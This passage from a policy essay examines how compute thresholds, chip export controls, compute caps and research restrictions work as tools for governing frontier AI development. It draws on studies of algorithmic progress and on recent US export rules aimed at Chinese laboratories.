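Distillation, by contrast, can keep a model under the thresholds. Training DistilBERT took 3% of its teacher's training compute. At that ratio, the student of a $10^{26}$ FLOP model would need $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The EU counts the compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic data, but the recital does not mention the compute that trained the teacher. A developer that buys text from another company's model may not know how much compute produced it. An early version of the New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, but the final law has no such clause.

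Reinforcement learning is a partial loophole, even though California's law explicitly counts it and the EU's wording is broad enough to include it. The first reasoning models gained about as much from it as they would have from ten times more pre-training, while using less than 20% more compute. A model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of pre-training would therefore have used less than $6 \times 10^{25}$ in total, which is under the American threshold, and matched the benchmark scores of an older model trained on $5 \times 10^{26}$. Some developers now use more compute for post-training than for pre-training, so more of the compute behind further gains is counted toward the thresholds.

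None of these laws counts inference compute. About half of the gain from the first reasoning models came from letting them write more before answering, so a user with plenty of chips can get better results from a model below the threshold than its training compute suggests. Legislators would struggle to close this gap with rules applied at training, because the amount of inference compute depends on what users do later.

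### Who reaches a capability first

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that a training-compute threshold that becomes less effective over time can still be useful if the largest developers always reach new capabilities first. Better efficiency lets more people afford a given level of performance, which they call the access effect, and gives everyone more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

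For example, suppose methods improve tenfold and everyone adopts them. A developer that trains with $10^{25}$ FLOP can then match what used to take $10^{26}$, while a leader that trains with $10^{27}$ reaches what would have taken $10^{28}$. Existing capabilities spread to developers with less compute, but the leader still reaches new ones first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers should test for dangers and share what they find, and that governments should use the time before new capabilities spread to prepare defences.

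On this argument, a threshold is a warning system and only has to cover the leading developers. How much warning it gives depends on the gap in compute and the rate of improvement. If the improvement is threefold a year, a tenfold gap closes in about two years. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of cheaper open-weight models have often replicated expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. That suggests either faster progress or a lot of help from the leading developers' published methods and outputs.

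Fogelson and colleagues also ask whether developers on a small fixed budget ever really catch up, and they find that the answer depends on what one measures. Let effective compute grow by a factor $a$ a year for the small developer, who benefits only from better hardware and methods, and by a larger factor $b$ for the leader, who also spends more each year. If $P$ turns compute into performance, the small developer catches up when

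$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0$$

They call such a measure "meek" and any other "mighty". A measure with an upper limit is always meek, since both developers end up close to the limit. Under mild conditions, a measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than $\ln \ln C$, which itself grows extremely slowly.

The gap between a small developer and the leader can shrink on one measure while growing on another. Suppose the small developer's model has a time horizon of one hour and the leader's has one of eight hours. If a task is a chain of independent steps, as in a simple model that Fogelson's team cites, the first succeeds at one-hour tasks 50% of the time and the second 92%. If both horizons grow 20-fold, the success rates become 97% and nearly 100%, so that gap shrinks from 42 percentage points to about three, while the gap between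 the horizons grows from seven hours to 140. Similarly, a cheap phone can beat the world chess champion even though the strongest engines are far stronger than the phone.

Many dangerous capabilities seem to depend on a model reaching a fixed level of ability. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the main steps of making a biological weapon, further improvement may add little harm, and developers with small budgets will eventually reach that level too. Other risks seem to depend on how a model compares with others, such as the risk that an attacker exploits a weakness before defenders can respond. A threshold that covers only the leading developers fits this second kind of risk better.

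The theorem describes the long run and gives no dates. Gaps on the bounded measures widen before they close, so a regulator could face years in which only the leaders matter. The result also assumes that better methods keep reaching everyone. Fogelson and colleagues accept that leaders may keep some methods secret, which would slow the others but stop them only if shared progress ended altogether.

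### If the next advance is an idea

Secrecy matters more if Sutskever is right that progress now depends on research. Pilz and colleagues' argument holds when the leaders get each new method at about the same time as everyone else. A smaller company that discovers a method and keeps it secret could reach new capabilities first. If the method cut the compute needed by a factor of 30, a run of $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would match an ordinary run of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and stay below every threshold in the table of laws.

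The Commission could still classify such a model as a systemic risk if it learned of the model and the company put it on the European market. The American laws have no equivalent. California only encourages developers to report safety incidents involving models outside its definition.

This will probably be uncommon, because a company with a promising method usually wants a larger run. More compute improves the new method too, and rivals may be close behind. SSI, for example, arranged a tenfold increase in its compute. The discoverer's best model may therefore cross the threshold before release. The harder problem would come later, once the method leaks or others rediscover it and many groups can train comparable models below the threshold.

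Even if SSI trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, it would have few legal duties. The heavier duties in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and SSI had no product by late November 2026. If it used the model only internally, it would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a risk plan and would not face the laws' main fines.

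### Other triggers

A revenue test is the simplest alternative, and it spares small companies. New York's amendments replaced a compute-based test for "large" developers with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But both states apply the revenue test in addition to the compute threshold, so it can only remove duties and cannot extend them to a dangerous model trained with little compute. It also uses the previous year's revenue, which is a poor guide to a laboratory that has raised billions for research and sells nothing.

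A threshold based on research spending would suit a research-driven phase better, because that spending includes the experiments that produce new methods as well as the final training runs. The FRONTIER Act would use spending as one of two tests. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a developer would count as "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had spent $1 billion or more on developing AI and its revenue had passed $50 million. For a "very large" developer, the two amounts are $10 billion and $5 billion. SSI would still not count as large if it had no revenue, because the bill requires developers to meet both tests. Requiring only one of them would fix that.

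A spending test would miss some capable followers, though. At its 2025 rate, MiniMax would spend about $760 million in 36 months even if all its staff costs counted, while Z.ai would pass $1 billion in about two years. Companies also have some freedom in what they book as AI development. The money needed to copy a given capability falls even faster than the compute, since chips get cheaper too. If methods improve threefold and hardware 1.3-fold each year, it drops tenfold in 1.7 years.

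Tested capability is closest to what lawmakers care about. The EU already allows models to be placed in its systemic-risk class on this basis, and the U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, another federal bill, would have officials set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation. But a developer can test a model only after training at least part of it, and by then someone may have stolen it or started using it inside the company. According to a recital in the EU law, some capabilities may become clear only after release. Test results also depend on how much inference compute the tester uses, and developers can train a model for a known test or test it without drawing out its full ability.

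Someone also has to choose which of the thousands of models released each year to test, and training compute is still the cheapest way to narrow the list. One workable approach is to combine a lower compute threshold, perhaps $10^{24}$ FLOP, with testing. Developers of models above the threshold would only have to run a standard set of tests and report the results, and heavier duties would apply only to models that fail. This threshold would cover the $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP model in the example above. The tests would have to be cheap, because a developer that spent $1.7 million on training cannot pay for the evaluations that Anthropic or OpenAI commission.

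## Limits on chips and caps on computing

A compute threshold imposes duties on developers of large training runs but lets them proceed. Governments can also restrict computing by controlling who may buy advanced chips or by capping how much compute anyone may use. If AI progress now depends on ideas, such limits might do little to slow it, since some of the best ideas came from experiments that fit on one server.

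### Which ideas a cap would have blocked

Barnett used his catalogue of 36 pre-training innovations to test two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits how many operations a researcher or company may use in a given period, for example $10^{21}$ FLOP a month. Regulators could enforce it by rationing time on a central cloud service or by requiring counters on the chips. A hardware cap limits the chips that each actor may own and use. A cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s would allow five H100s or 16 A100s. To enforce it, regulators would need a central chip register and a way to check where each chip is.

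Barnett then counted how many of the innovations had published experiments that would have fit under a given cap. A cap at GPT-2's training compute, roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, would have blocked only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. Both caps are very strict. The GPT-2 figure is one fifty-thousandth of California's threshold, and a single H100 running at its rated speed would reach it in 23 days. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which probably have enough hardware already.

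The count probably overstates what a hardware cap would block, because it records the machines that researchers had, which may be more than they needed. Under a cap they could also leave the machines running longer. At a third of their rated speed, eight H100s do

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{15}}{3} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 8.4 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP a year}$$

The Chinchilla study, at $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, would have taken about 15 months on such a machine. The largest entry in the catalogue would have taken four and a half years. The only methods that could not be developed this way are those for coordinating thousands of chips, which nobody limited to eight chips would need. A monthly FLOP allowance is harder to wait out. At $10^{21}$ FLOP a month, the Chinchilla study would take almost nine years, unless several groups pooled their allowances.

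Other omissions make the caps look weaker than they would be. Besides failed attempts, the catalogue leaves out the earlier research that each idea built on and much of the later work that showed an idea holding up at scale. If the real compute total were ten times the published one, FlashAttention, a faster way of computing the Transformer's comparisons between tokens, would use about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and exceed the GPT-2 cap, while the Transformer would stay well under it. The cap would also become more restrictive over time. If the trend in the catalogue continues, the median innovation of 2028 will use 500 times as much compute as the cap allows.

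Scarce compute would also change what researchers look for. Barnett expects strong caps to push researchers towards methods that take less compute to develop and that help systems trained with less compute. That should worry regulators, because such methods let someone build a dangerous model without breaking the cap.

### Counting ideas and weighing them

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because the largest gains appear only in large runs. Limits would then make better methods harder to use and to notice. Some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, and a researcher limited to small runs would discard those methods.

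The two findings are compatible because Barnett counts ideas, while Gundlach's team measures how much each one contributed. In Barnett's count, a slightly simpler form of normalisation counts as much as the Transformer. Gundlach's team attributes 88% of the gain from 2012 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The GPT-2 cap would have allowed the published Transformer experiments, which used a fiftieth of the permitted compute, but not the Chinchilla study, which used fifty times the permitted amount.

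Researchers under the GPT-2 cap could have found the Transformer, but they would have gained much less from it. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, its advantage over the older LSTM design is about 70 times larger at $10^{26}$ FLOP than at the cap, though this extrapolates far beyond their measurements. The direct loss is far larger, since a developer held to the cap has 50,000 times less compute than one training at $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a cap that tight would stop frontier training regardless of its effect on research.

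What matters then is how long the cap would hold, meaning how soon better methods would let someone reach today's frontier with GPT-2's compute:

$$t = \frac{\ln 50{,}000}{\ln g}$$

If methods improve threefold a year ($g = 3$), the answer is about ten years. At the 1.6-fold rate from the NanoGPT speedrun for very small models, it is 23 years. The slower rate seems closer to what capped researchers would manage without help. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress available at $10^{16}$ FLOP comes to perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law. Distillation could shorten the time a lot, because frontier models already exist and a capped developer could train on their output. Barnett's result therefore matters mostly for the rate $g$. A cap that leaves half the ideas within reach still delays progress by years if it also keeps people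 from scaling those ideas up.

### Export controls as a test

No government has imposed a general cap on compute. The closest thing to a trial is the export controls that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has placed on advanced chips for China since October 2022.

The restrictions make a poor experiment because they kept changing. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Quartz (2026) described concerns that Chinese companies then bought NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China with case-by-case review. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026)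 reminded exporters that sales to Chinese companies' foreign units had needed a licence all along. Chinese companies could also rent computing capacity legally. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside the export rules.

Chinese laboratories thus had fewer chips than their American rivals, but they still had access to some. DeepSeek's V3 is the best example of ingenuity under those conditions. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which NVIDIA had designed to comply with the first controls, in about an eleventh of the GPU-hours that Llama 3.1 took. DeepSeek developed several of the methods that made this possible. But it used about 2,000 of these chips for two months, 250 times as many as Barnett's eight-chip cap would allow. V3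 shows what good researchers can do with a moderate amount of compute, but it is weak evidence of what they could do with almost none.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is harder to interpret. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, and ranked third on one widely used index a day after its announcement. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Chris McGuire reports a White House statement that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data illicitly taken from American models. McGuire adds that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. If the allegation is true, K3 is better evidence of leaks in the controls than of ideas replacing chips.

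Distillation further complicates the test, because a laboratory that distills another developer's model benefits from that developer's compute. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese laboratories achieve with domestic chips, staff and data from what they derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. They ask how the gap would change if American developers slowed down. Followers that mainly copy would soon have less to copy, while those with strong research of their own would keep catching up.

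### How large the gap is

Estimates of the distance between Chinese or open-weight models and the frontier use different yardsticks. (Open-weight models are ones anyone can download, and the strongest are mostly Chinese.)

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months |
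| US and UK governments, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on cyber tasks | About 6 months |
| McGuire, July 2026 | Chinese and US models generally | 6 to 8 months |
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days |

Scores give a less settled picture. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models within 2.7% of each other. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) pointed out that by December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. No Chinese model was in the top ten. Part of the drop came from a revision of the index in late October, since the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. Qi thinks the new version is fairer because it puts more emphasis on long software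 and research tasks. A three-month lag and an 18-point gap can both be right if the leaders are improving quickly, because each month of lag then means a larger difference in scores.

Seven months is also about what one would expect from a shortage of chips. Suppose Chinese developers train with a tenth of the leaders' compute and use equally good methods. With effective compute at the frontier growing 13.5-fold a year, they would trail by

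$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 13.5} \approx 0.88 \text{ years}$$

or between ten and eleven months. A seven-month lag corresponds to a 4.6-fold gap, so better methods, copying and undeclared chips together have to account for a factor of about 2.2. That is a useful amount, but it is far from making chips irrelevant. The tenfold figure is itself a guess, based loosely on Anthropic's spending compared with that of MiniMax and Z.ai.

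### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026 the United States closed much of the rental route. BIS (2026) said its new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such compute have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

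"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For 16-bit arithmetic that gives

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16} = 750{,}000 \text{ TFLOP/s}$$

or about 750 H100s. At a third of their rated speed, 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about 20 weeks, but would need more than twelve years for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. They come close to the thousand H100s that Barnett projects for the median innovation of 2028. So the rule leaves Chinese companies room for most of the experiments behind published ideas and very little for frontier training. It adds up data centres that operate as a linked whole, which matters for a single large run but much less for experiments, since a company can do those in separate places.

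The companies expect this to hurt them. Moonshot thinks the interval between its major releases could double from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, the average age of Moonshot's best model would then rise from three months to six. This is a secondhand estimate of the worst case, but a company whose progress depended mainly on ideas would have less reason to expect such a delay.

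Z.ai's case suggests that chip limits can delay a model but may also prompt ideas that save computing. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November, and the new rule could push that into 2027. One of the sources blamed the existing delay partly on American developers' better safeguards against distillation, so chips are only part of the cause. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says it performs as well as models three or four times that size. If outside tests confirm this, it will be a good example of scarcity producing the kind of idea Barnett had in mind.

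### Adding limits on research

Barnett warned against reading his result as proof that nobody can manage algorithmic progress. He thinks compute caps need support from other measures, such as legal frameworks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that shows what this combination might involve. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

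Barnett's catalogue shows why the training limit is paired with a ban on research. Its largest entry used $3.85 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so the limit alone would not have blocked any of the 36 innovations. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today would fit under the limit in a little over four years, or in two years at tenfold a year. The research ban is meant to prevent this.

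A milder option is to restrict only publication. This would slow followers who rely on the leaders' papers, and leading companies already keep many methods to themselves. But it would barely slow the leaders, and it would make their work harder for outsiders to check. It would also be hard for one country to do alone, since DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories publish widely used methods.

Verification is the most obvious difficulty. A server with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts, as much as a few electric ovens, and inspectors have no practical way to find every such machine. Some of the work needs no chips at all. Inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and audits of their employers, which would work better against a large laboratory than against a small group. That may be enough for methods whose value shows only at scale, because somebody eventually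 has to test them on a large cluster, but it would not be enough for modest improvements that add up.

Defining the forbidden research is no easier. Universities produced seven of the innovations in the catalogue, and a method that makes a language model more efficient often does the same for a model that predicts protein structures. A strict ban would probably cover even the NanoGPT speedrun. The usual precedent is US law on nuclear weapons, which treats design information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. But that law covers a narrow subject with few civilian uses, whereas machine learning is a general tool with a huge number of practitioners. Around 2000, American courts also recognised source code as protected speech in disputes over encryption exports. Policy has lately moved away from controlling information. The November rule tightened access to chips, but according to Morrison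 Foerster it also removed the export classification that the Diffusion Rule had created for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Barnett acknowledges that restricting innovation would delay AI's benefits as well as its risks, but thinks some delay is worth it for safer and less destabilising development. People who think the danger is remote will disagree. Even those who agree need to consider whether a ban would mainly restrict open academic research, which is the easiest part of the field to police and probably not the most dangerous.

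### What monitors could still see

Even if progress came to depend more on research, large data centres could still be counted, because a site that draws a gigawatt is visible from orbit and on the electricity grid. But its size does not show what the chips are doing. For example, satellites could not have detected that the share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

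Outsiders can also track research staff through hiring, job changes and publications, and a sudden stop in publication can be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. But headcount becomes a worse measure of research effort as AI agents take on more of the work, and many AI companies publish so little that a lack of papers from one of them is normal.

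Publicly traded companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai report their spending in their accounts. SSI is private and has disclosed little beyond the money it has raised. One laboratory's methods could be ten times as efficient as those of another with the same chips, staff and budget, and outsiders would learn this only when one of them released a model, which SSI may not do for years.

A monitor would therefore need to see a laboratory's internal records, especially its measurements of how much compute each new method saves. METR's assessment of Anthropic came closest to this kind of access, but Anthropic took part voluntarily and redacted most of the key evidence.
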